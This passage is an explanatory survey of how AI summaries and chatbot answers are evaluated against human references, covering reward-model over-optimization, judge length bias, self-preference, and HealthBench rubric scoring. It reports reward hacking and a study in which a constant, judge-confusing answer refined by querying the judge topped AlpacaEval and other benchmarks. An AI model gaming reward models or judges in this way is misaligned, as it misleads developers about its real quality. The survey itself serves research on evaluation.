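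The references average 0 on the reward scale, so any positive score is above the average human reference. The over-optimized summaries scored even higher than the good ones. The researchers could tell that the good summaries' lead over the references was real, and that the over-optimized summaries' lead came from exploiting the evaluator, only because they had people compare the summaries with the references at each stage.

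ROUGE, an older metric, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with the reference. When Stiennon and colleagues selected the best of up to 2,048 samples by ROUGE, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than when they selected by the reward model.

### Scores computed against the old references

A poor reference can also make a good system look bad. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared three systems on 100 new CNN articles and 100 new BBC articles. One was an instruction-tuned GPT-3 model that, as far as the researchers knew, hadn't been trained on the standard summarization datasets. BRIO was trained to imitate the references in those datasets, and T0 was trained on the datasets along with many other tasks. Three people judged each article's summaries and could pick more than one as the best. The researchers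 also computed ROUGE-L scores on older articles that had references. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the summary and the reference.

| System | Best CNN summary (people) | ROUGE-L on CNN | Best BBC summary (people) | ROUGE-L on XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 24.7 | 57% | 20.6 |
| BRIO | 36% | 31.4 | 20% | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 28.5 | 30% | 35.8 |

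For BBC stories, ROUGE-L ranked the systems in exactly the opposite order to people. Researchers had generally considered a difference of 5 ROUGE points large enough to trust, but BRIO led GPT-3 by 20 points and people still preferred GPT-3. The human and automatic tests used different articles, but this is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. BRIO scored higher on ROUGE-L because it reproduced the style of the introductory sentences written by BBC journalists.

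Removing the reference didn't solve the problem. Goyal and colleagues tried seven reference-free metrics, and none matched people's rankings for both kinds of summary. Two of them, FactCC and DAE, were trained with the old references as positive examples of factual summaries, so they could still carry over the references' flaws even though they used no reference when scoring.

The study included no human-written summaries, so it can't show how GPT-3 compared with people. But it shows that a system's score against these references is weak evidence of whether readers will like its summaries.

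### Paying writers for new summaries

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rate the datasets' reference summaries and summaries by ten language models. Most of the models scored higher than the references. On XSum, the references averaged 0.37 for faithfulness, where 1 means that every rater found the summary consistent with the article. The best GPT-3 model, which Goyal and colleagues had also tested, scored 0.97. When the researchers gave it five XSum references as examples, its score fell to 0.77.

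They then hired six freelance writers through Upwork, a site for contract work. The writers had experience with blog posts and product descriptions, and they had to pass a test in which they summarized five articles. They received $4 for each summary of about 50 words, which took around 12 to 15 minutes. Crowdworkers rated a sample of the new summaries on the same scales:

| Summaries | Faithfulness (0–1) | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
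|---|---|---|---|
| Stored references | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| GPT-3 | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |

The model's lead in relevance was 0.95 over the stored references but 0.14 over the freelancers' summaries, and its lead in coherence became a small deficit. Most of its apparent superiority had come from the poor quality of the references. The table's comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the freelancers worked from complete BBC articles, while the stored XSum references were paired with articles missing their first sentence. That would raise the freelancers' faithfulness relative to the references, but it can't explain the low coherence of the CNN/DailyMail bullets.

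In a direct test, six people compared 100 pairs of summaries without knowing which ones freelancers had written. To keep length from affecting the result, the researchers adjusted the model's prompt until its summaries averaged 52 words, close to the freelancers' 53. The model kept exceeding its limit, so they had to ask for 25 words. Overall, the judges liked the model's summaries and the freelancers' equally.

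However, the judges barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.07. Some judges consistently favored the model and others the people. The two styles were quite different. The passages GPT-3 copied from an article averaged 12 words, while the freelancers' averaged 2. One judge who had also worked as a writer rarely copied long passages but still preferred GPT-3's summaries 57% of the time. The tie therefore averages different tastes, and six other judges might have produced a winner.

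The metrics also improved when the new summaries served as references. On XSum, ROUGE-L scores computed against the stored references correlated negatively with the systems' faithfulness ratings (−0.27), but the correlation became clearly positive when Zhang and colleagues used the freelancers' summaries instead. The formula hadn't changed, so the old references must have caused much of the earlier failure.

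### Newer models and longer documents

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) found in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* that people still preferred human summaries to those of newer models on harder material. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models on Chinese web novels, popular science, groups of news stories, recorded scientific talks and European Union laws. Many of the human references, including editors' synopses of the novels and the official summaries of the laws, were better suited to the task than CNN's bullets.

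Three crowdworkers judged each set of six summaries without knowing that a person had written one of them. Depending on the model, they ranked the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. Human summaries scored higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher for coherence. Judge models also favored the human summaries overall, after the researchers excluded each model's ratings of its own summaries to avoid self-preference.

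Liu and colleagues then collected a fresh human baseline. They gave 81 crowdworkers the same instructions as the models, allowed up to two hours per summary and banned AI tools. This table shows how far people led the average model on a 5-point scale, using 24 documents of each type:

| Material | Informativeness: stored | Informativeness: fresh | Faithfulness: stored | Faithfulness: fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
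| Web novels | +0.40 | +0.45 | +0.34 | +0.38 |
| Popular science | +0.34 | +0.43 | +0.37 | +0.45 |
| Groups of news stories | +0.38 | +0.44 | +0.32 | +0.38 |
| Scientific talks | +0.35 | +0.39 | +0.29 | +0.32 |
| EU laws | +0.45 | +0.51 | +0.38 | +0.44 |

Each increase is small for a sample of 24, but the new summaries clearly didn't erase the human lead, unlike the freelancers' summaries, which had erased GPT-3's lead. Here the stored references were already about as good as a motivated person could write.

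Document length probably does more than the rating method to explain why earlier studies rated models more highly than Liu and colleagues did. Liu and colleagues argue that a single overall preference mixes fluency with content, but that can't be the full explanation, because their own judges also gave an overall ranking and put people first. In the popular science set, judge models scored people's summaries only 0.18 higher on informativeness for the shortest third of the papers, compared with 0.54 for the longest third. A typical CNN article is much shorter than a scientific paper, so newer models could still match or beat people at 50-word news summaries.

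The selection of judges may also have affected the result. Five experts first rated sample summaries, and only the 167 of 787 applicants whose scores resembled the experts' could take part. This keeps out careless workers, but it also favors people who share the experts' tastes. It partly explains why agreement, with an alpha of at least 0.70 on every scale, was much higher than in Zhang and colleagues' study.

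Specialists also preferred expert work in a smaller medical test. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), reviewers compared an expert's summary of research with summaries by GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and a Claude Sonnet model. They chose the expert's summary as the best in 52% of 50 responses, about twice the rate expected by chance, but it scored only slightly higher on the rubric. They correctly identified the expert's summary 64% of the time, so respect for a colleague's work may have influenced some choices. These models are older than the ones Liu and colleagues tested.

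### Faithfulness errors that ratings miss

Readers may prefer a summary that contains a mistake, either because they don't notice it or because they care more about other qualities. In an example from Stiennon and colleagues, seven labelers compared two summaries of a post by a woman who was nervous about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary said she had doubts about trying on dresses, though she never said so. The other was accurate but left out most of the post. Four labelers chose the inaccurate one. Their choice may have been reasonable, but a win rate doesn't show that the preferred summary contained an error.

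Asking people directly about faithfulness doesn't always help. *Averaging Bias* (2026) argues that when people label a whole summary as faithful, they are responding to its average sentence, so many summaries with that label contain an error. Suppose that 5% of sentences are wrong and that errors occur independently. The average sentence looks fine, but 23% of five-sentence summaries contain at least one mistake:

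$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$$

The study used judge models to check summaries one sentence at a time. To test whether the judges were reliable enough, an annotator labeled 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing the judges' answers or the original labels. The most accurate judge disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset. This rate was within the limits the study's method required, but too high to trust the judge's label for any single sentence.

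Training on overall preferences could make such errors more common if preferences favor detail. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026), researchers trained a summarizer to stay consistent with its source, and it learned to leave out some details it might get wrong. GPT-4o-mini, as the judge, preferred summaries from a model trained only to imitate human references. When the researchers asked it for its reasons, they found that the summaries it preferred contained more detail than necessary. The researchers had an interest in explaining away their own system's loss, and a judge model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Still, a reader who cares most about accuracy would have the opposite preference.

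Checking every claim against the source can also unfairly penalize human summaries. Liu and colleagues used four automatic methods that split summaries into claims and check each one. When the methods used only the original paper, human summaries of popular science scored 0.689, while the models averaged 0.741. When the methods also used web search, the human summaries no longer scored lower. The human writers had often added background to help ordinary readers, and much of it was true but not in the paper.

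## Reward models and chatbot win rates

A request such as "plan a weekend in Lisbon" has many good answers, so developers seldom grade a chatbot by its similarity to one human text. They train it on scores from a reward model and often rank it by its win rate against fixed reference answers, which may also come from a chatbot. Both numbers can rise while the answers get worse. With reward models, this risk grows as developers optimize the chatbot more heavily for the score, but a judge model can favor text that people like less even when nobody has optimized that text for the judge's score.

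### Fitting a reward model to choices

To fit rewards to people's choices under the Bradley–Terry model, developers show the reward model many pairs and penalize it for giving a low probability to the answer the person chose. If the person chose *A* over *B*, the penalty is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function. Each training step pushes *r*(*A*) up and *r*(*B*) down in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the wrong choice. If the rewards are equal, that probability is 0.5 and the push is strong. If the model already gives *A* a 95% chance, the push is a tenth as large. When people split 75% to 25% over a pair, the pushes in the two directions balance at a difference of log 3, or about 1.1.

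The loss is computed only on pairs of answers that people compared, so the reward can be inaccurate for answers unlike those. A reward model can also lower the loss by rewarding a feature that merely accompanies good answers. In an example from Gao and colleagues, informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length. A chatbot can then score higher by writing longer answers that are no more informative.

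### How far a reward can be pushed

Gao and colleagues measured what happens to quality as a chatbot is pushed toward a higher reward. Doing this with people would have taken a huge number of judgments, so they used a model in their place:

1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the "gold" standard of quality.
2. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred.
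3. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of these labels.
4. The researchers optimized a chatbot against a proxy, using best-of-*n* sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked its gold score.

They measured optimization by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized chatbot and the original. For best-of-*n* sampling, the divergence depends only on the number of samples:

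$$d^2 = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With the original chatbot's average gold score set to 0, these curves fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(a - b\log d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the proxy and on the method. In both formulas *a* gives the early gain, and *b* controls how soon the gain turns into a loss. Setting the slope of the best-of-*n* curve to zero gives *a* − 2*bd* = 0, so the peak is at *d* = *a*/2*b*, with a gold score of *a*²/4*b*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

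| Samples drawn (*n*) | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The proxy's score keeps rising down the table. Suppose a human reference has a gold score of 0.9 and the proxy scores it accurately. The chatbot is better than the reference from about 17 samples to about 2,800. After that it is worse again, but the proxy still scores it higher.

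For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1). Reinforcement learning moves a chatbot much further from its starting point than best-of-*n* sampling does for a similar change in score, so *d* is a poor way to compare the two methods. Their gold curves look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and its predictions held when they drew up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so they could withstand more optimization. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. A larger chatbot started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but the quality of its answers peaked at almost the same divergence.

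Adding a KL penalty like the one in the summarization experiment worked much like stopping training early. It limited how far the chatbot moved from its starting point, but didn't raise the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Collecting new labels during training should help more. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the training into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add an estimated *b* × *d* × log *k* to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimization, with diminishing gains.

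### What a gold model cannot show

The experiment treats the gold model's errors as quality. If the gold model overrates long answers, a chatbot that learns to ramble gets a higher gold score, and that score peaks later than human ratings would. The proxies are especially likely to share such errors because they learned from the gold model's labels and, like the gold model, are GPT-3 models. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. They also warn that the curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

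The comparison also included no human-written answers, so although the curves show that quality can peak and then fall, they can't show where a chatbot overtakes a person.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4 win rates in place of gold scores. The reinforcement-learning formula fit these results well too, though a simple quadratic in *d* did about equally well. Over-optimization therefore doesn't require a separate reward model.

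Checking whether a math answer is correct doesn't require a gold model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) used best-of-*n* sampling on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. As *n* grew, accuracy rose at first and then fell, and a flawed gold model can't have caused the fall.

### Why more selection can make answers worse

When errors are independent and normally distributed, as in the earlier table of score and quality, selecting for higher scores always raises average quality, so such errors don't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues think that optimization mostly pushes the chatbot toward answers unlike those the proxy learned from, where its scores are less reliable.

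*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows how a fall can happen even when the scores are normally distributed. Suppose that correct answers have a higher average reward than wrong ones, but the wrong answers' rewards are more spread out. With a few samples, the top-scoring answer is usually correct. With many, the luckiest wrong answer overtakes the best correct one. If μ is the average reward and σ the standard deviation, with *c* for correct and *w* for wrong, the number of samples *n* at which this happens roughly satisfies

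$$\log n = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^2$$

The crossover is very sensitive to the spread of wrong answers' scores. If correct answers average 1 point higher than wrong ones and have a standard deviation of 1, the crossover comes at about 7 samples when the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5. At 1.3 it comes at about 260, and at 1.2 at about 270,000. The formula is approximate and doesn't give the exact peak in accuracy, but it suggests why a reward model can look safe in a test with 100 samples and fail in one with 1,000.

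*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, where extremely large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. It proves that a model can then get an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to its starting point, by very occasionally producing an answer with an enormous reward.

To see how, suppose that the original model has a 1 in *t*² chance of producing an answer with a reward above *t*. A new model produces such answers with probability 10/*t* and otherwise behaves as before. This adds at least about 10 to the average reward:

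- For *t* = 1,000, the new model does this in 1% of its answers, at a KL divergence of about 0.08.
- For *t* = 1,000,000, it does this once in 100,000 answers, at a divergence of about 0.00015.

Nearly all the other answers stay the same, so quality hardly changes. A KL penalty can't prevent this, because the divergence is tiny. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, scoring above 1,000 on 1% of answers would instead require a divergence of around 5,000.

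A similar problem arises when a developer keeps only answers that score above some threshold. If the scoring errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, the average quality of the kept answers falls back to that of ordinary answers as the threshold rises, because extremely high scores almost always come from extremely large errors. If the errors are independent of quality and have light enough tails, average quality keeps rising with the threshold.

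The theorem shows that such a model exists, but training may not find it. The rewards from real reward models also seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 outputs from a Llama chatbot with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the rewards looked roughly normal. They also searched directly for high-reward text. Using the best text they found in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Because that text was so improbable, this would require a divergence of 13.35, about the same as taking the best of 1.7 million samples.

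*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise describes widely used open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and its experiments required artificially created heavy tails. So heavy tails probably don't explain the over-optimization observed so far. But light tails don't guarantee safety. The reassuring theorems also assume that errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think this assumption is false for real reward models.

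### Tests on newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard and Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as proxies. They wanted to know how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

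$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Pushing *K* far beyond log *M* brings no further gain and risks over-optimization.

They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to select from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The peak gold score closely followed √log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons (R² = 0.992 for the smallest proxy). √log *M* grew by only 40% while the data grew 500-fold, so each further improvement takes far more data than the last. The pattern held when they added enough noise that about a third of the labels disagreed with the gold model. The exact formula is less certain, since log *M* fit the smallest proxy almost as well (R² = 0.990).

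In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that a more accurate evaluator is often not a better one to train on. Their gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with the higher-voted story in each pair counted as the better one. They trained smaller judges on this model's judgments. The smaller judges then chose between pairs of new stories by a writing model, which learned to favor the kind of story they chose.

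Some of the small judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, the gold judge gave higher peak ratings to the writers trained by judges that answered immediately.

Training raised one reasoning judge's agreement with the gold judge from 60.0% to 83.2%. The writer trained with this judge reached a gold Elo rating of 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, this drop means that the gold judge would choose the earlier version about 85% of the time. By the end of the run, a writer trained with a judge of the same kind that hadn't received the extra training was rated 542, higher than the writer trained with the more accurate judge.

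This comparison doesn't show that reasoning makes judges worse to train on, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The gold judge agreed with Reddit's votes on 79% of new pairs of human stories, but Raychev and colleagues didn't establish that people would agree with it about the stories the writers produced after heavy training. A smaller follow-up with a different learned judge was inconclusive.

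### Win rates and long answers

AlpacaEval, a widely used chatbot benchmark, shows how a win rate against fixed reference answers works. It has 805 instructions. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe the calculation:

1. The tested chatbot answers every instruction.
2. A judge model sees each answer next to the stored reference answer, in random order.
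3. The judge gives a probability that the tested chatbot's answer is better.
4. The win rate is the average of these probabilities:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P\big(\text{judge prefers the tested answer to instruction } i\big)$$

GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, both provides the reference answers and acts as the judge. A win rate above 50% therefore means that GPT-4 Turbo rated another chatbot's answers above its own, and does not directly measure how those answers compare with human ones.

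The designers did not correct for length at first because people in their data also tended to prefer longer answers. But developers could exploit the judge's preference for length far more than a person's. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 64.3% when the researchers told it to answer in as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when they told it to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information.

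To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues fitted a model of the judge's choices with three parts:

$$P(\text{tested answer wins}) = \sigma\big(\text{chatbot} + \text{length} + \text{instruction}\big)$$

The first part measures how good the chatbot is relative to the reference model. The second depends on the difference in length and levels off for large differences. The third accounts for some instructions suiting one chatbot better than another. Setting the second part to zero gives an estimate of how often the chatbot would win if its answers were as long as the reference answers.

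| Chatbot | Concise answers: raw → corrected win rate | Ordinary answers: raw → corrected | Detailed answers: raw → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% → 15.8% | 9.2% → 19.3% | 12.8% → 22.0% |

The correction removed most of GPT-4 Turbo's gain from longer answers, but Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points between its concise and detailed versions. Some of that gain may reflect better answers, since a concise answer can leave out something useful. The correction also raised the win rate of a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote relatively short answers, from 15.8% to 30.2%, moving it up 20 places. Many of the chatbots that fell furthest were open models trained on human preferences, as one would expect if their training had exploited the judge's bias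 toward longer answers.

The corrected ranking also correlated slightly better with a leaderboard based on human votes (0.98 instead of 0.94). This is some evidence that the correction removed a real error, though the difference was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). The correction adjusts only for length, so a chatbot can still gain from other features that the judge overrates.

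### A constant answer with a high win rate

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested the extreme case. They submitted a program that ignored the instruction and returned the same irrelevant text every time. People would give such a program a win rate of zero, but its results were among the best on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Constant answer | Best verified chatbot at the time |
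|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-corrected | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

A self-praising answer repeated for every question won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval. The text that succeeded confused the judge about what it was comparing. The researchers refined this text by repeatedly querying the judge. They had no access to the benchmarks' instructions, so keeping the test questions secret wouldn't have stopped them.

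The program can't answer anything, so its win rate comes entirely from exploiting the evaluator. A very high win rate is therefore possible without a single useful answer, and an evaluator that agrees with human rankings of honest entries can still score a dishonest one highly. A person reading a few of the answers would have noticed the problem immediately. The result doesn't mean that high-ranking chatbots had cheated.

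AlpacaEval's length correction is the clearest example of a benchmark being changed to counter gaming, but it was introduced six months before this result and addresses a different weakness. It even raised the constant answer's win rate, which was 76.9% before the correction, because the answer was short. Zheng and colleagues called for benchmarks to add defenses against this kind of cheating.

### Judges that prefer model-written text

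A judge can also be wrong about honest answers, for instance by favoring its own. This self-preference is hard to measure because a judge that picks its own answer may be right. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by asking people to make the same choices. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. Five language models wrote their own versions and then chose which product, paper or film to recommend, with each model seeing every pair in both orders.

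If people and models choose the model-written text equally often, the models may just be recognizing better writing. If the models choose it more often, quality alone is a less likely explanation. These are the results for texts by GPT-4, with a last column calculated from the other two:

| Texts | Chosen by people | Chosen by models | Models' choice if people were split 50–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
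| Product descriptions | 36% | 89% | 94% |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% | 69% |
| Film summaries | 58% | 70% | 63% |

The last column uses the Bradley–Terry model. It treats the gap between people and models as a constant bonus *b* for model-written text, measured in log-odds:

$$b = \log\frac{p_{\text{models}}}{1-p_{\text{models}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{people}}}{1-p_{\text{people}}}$$

For product descriptions, *b* is about 2.7, so the models would choose an AI text 94% of the time even if people liked it only as much as the human one. The bonus is much smaller for abstracts and films, where people also preferred GPT-4's version, so the models' preference was partly justified. There was no bonus for GPT-3.5's film summaries, which people chose 57% of the time and the models 56%.

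The product result is the strongest, because people and models disagreed about which text was better. GPT-4 had also extracted the facts from the human description for the models to use, so the human and model descriptions contained similar facts. For films, the models had only the title and year, so their summaries may have included different facts from the human ones.

The human baseline is small, however. Laurito and colleagues hired 13 research assistants, with six judging each type of text, and call this part of the study preliminary. Six other people might have given noticeably different percentages, although the 53-point gap would probably remain.

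Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the same data to test whether each model favored its own writing over other models' writing. On product descriptions, models chose their own text over the human version 78.8% of the time and other models' text over the human version 77.5% of the time. Across all three types of text, the extra preference for their own was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The test would very probably have detected a difference of 5 points. The models in this study seem to have preferred model-written text to human text, with little or no extra preference for their own.

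If the bias is shared, using another company's model as the judge won't remove it from a comparison with human text. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in the question, but the analysis uses public data that others can check. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

Other studies do find some favoritism among related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Żatuchin, 2026) found that judges from four families of open models favored answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, even though no judge scored its own answers. A judge from another family would avoid that part of the bias.

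### When a judge is right to prefer itself

The strongest models often have the greatest preference for their own answers, which could be because they are biased or because their answers are better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations using math problems, factual questions and programming tasks, where they could check which answer was correct. Eleven models judged their own answers against those of seven others.

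Much of the self-preference was justified. The researchers looked at math problems that only one of the two models had answered correctly. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time.

These two figures are compatible because a strong model is rarely wrong when a weaker one is right. Suppose that in 100 such problems the judge's own answer is correct 96 times, and the judge chooses it each of those times. It also chooses its own answer in about 3.4 of the other four cases. Around 97% of its votes for itself are then correct, so high overall accuracy can hide a serious weakness in the cases where the other answer is better. Chen and colleagues found that having judges reason at length before giving a verdict reduced this weakness.

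Even a judge that votes for its own wrong answer may not be favoring itself, because a model that got a problem wrong may be unable to tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses the substitute just as often, its original choice did not depend on authorship.

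With this control, only about half of the re-examined findings stayed statistically significant. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B had voted for its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time, but it was 7.6 points more likely to vote for another model's wrong answers. On AlpacaEval questions, however, Qwen2.5-32B still favored its own worse answers by 11.9 points, although other language models judged which answers were worse.

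Telling a judge who made an output can create a bias where none existed. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections made by models, which avoids differences in writing style. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Hiding authorship is therefore worthwhile, but it can't remove a preference for a writing style.

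More capable judges aren't reliably fairer. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as about equally good. As a check, three experts grouped 1,000 answers from deliberately difficult cases by quality, and their groupings agreed with the automatic ones on 79.8% of pairs. Several of the models best at recognizing quality still strongly favored their own answers. Having judges compare answers on separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, cut the bias by an average of 31.5%. But every answer in the study came from a model, so the results would not show a bias toward model-written text that all 20 judges shared.

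## Physicians' answers and professional work as the reference

HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI released in May 2025, compares models' answers with ones physicians wrote for it. OpenAI's newest models outscored the physicians. Careless references are less likely to explain this result than the ones for photo captions or Reddit summaries. But a model assigned the scores by checking each answer against a list of criteria. In GDPval, which OpenAI released later that year, professionals compared whole pieces of work themselves, and even the best model in the first round lost to the human work slightly more than half the time.

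### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a message that needs an answer. Physicians wrote a rubric for each one, which is a list of criteria that a good answer should meet or avoid meeting. *ClinConsensus* (2026) counts 262 physicians and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is

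$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all criteria met}}{\text{sum of the positive points available}}$$

Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever. The rubric gives 10 points for listing the signs of an emergency, 6 for asking the child's age, 5 for advice on fluids and 4 for plain language, and it subtracts 8 for recommending too much medicine. A physician who lists the emergency signs in plain language gets 14 out of 25, or 0.56. A longer answer that meets all four positive criteria but recommends a dangerous dose gets 17 out of 25, or 0.68.

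*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) describes how OpenAI checked the grader against physicians. Physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on whether 29,511 answers met criteria from a set of 34 that many conversations share. The measure of agreement was macro-F1, which averages the grader's accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts with equal weight, and equals 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and a repeat of the test on a sample in the 2026 paper gave 0.707.

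That is about as well as physicians agree with each other, but they often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that differences between physicians and between criteria left 81.8% of the variance in their verdicts unexplained. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the unexplained variance comes from individual physicians judging inconsistently.

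Models had also written the answers in this check, so it supports using GPT-4.1 to compare models but doesn't show that GPT-4.1 grades a physician's terse reply fairly. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) has since collected 9,217 physician scores for responses by 160 clinicians and nine models, which could be used to test this.

### Physicians writing alone and editing

OpenAI compared its models' answers with answers physicians wrote alone and with model answers physicians had edited. Physicians writing alone scored lowest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Physicians' edits raised the scores of answers by models from September 2024, but not of answers by the April 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and o3. On the full benchmark, o3 scored 60 out of 100, compared with 32 for GPT-4o. OpenAI later reported 67.2 for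 GPT-5-thinking.

The editing result is harder to dismiss than the low score for unaided physicians, because an editor starts with everything the model wrote and only has to add what is missing. However, edits such as cutting padding or correcting a dose raise the score only if a criterion covers them.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often rubrics miss such errors. They had another model insert a single mistake into each of o3's answers to HealthBench questions, such as a wrong dose or a drug unsafe for the patient. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 of the altered answers, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the mistake would change the diagnosis or treatment.

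The altered answer most often got the same score as the original. Counting each tie as half a win, the original won 59.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Wrong doses were among the errors that the rubrics detected least often, even though the reviewers agreed that these mattered. Any mistakes in the original answers were in both versions, so they can't explain the ties. Physicians could therefore write safer answers than a model and get little credit for it, though HealthBench can't show whether they do.

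### A harder test with unlimited time

In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, with 525 tasks based on clinicians' own conversations with a chatbot. This time the physicians had unlimited time and web access. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

| Answers by | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
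| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

About a third of the tasks came from physicians who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI also gave extra weight to the hardest conversations. Both choices should have lowered the models' scores more than the physicians' scores.

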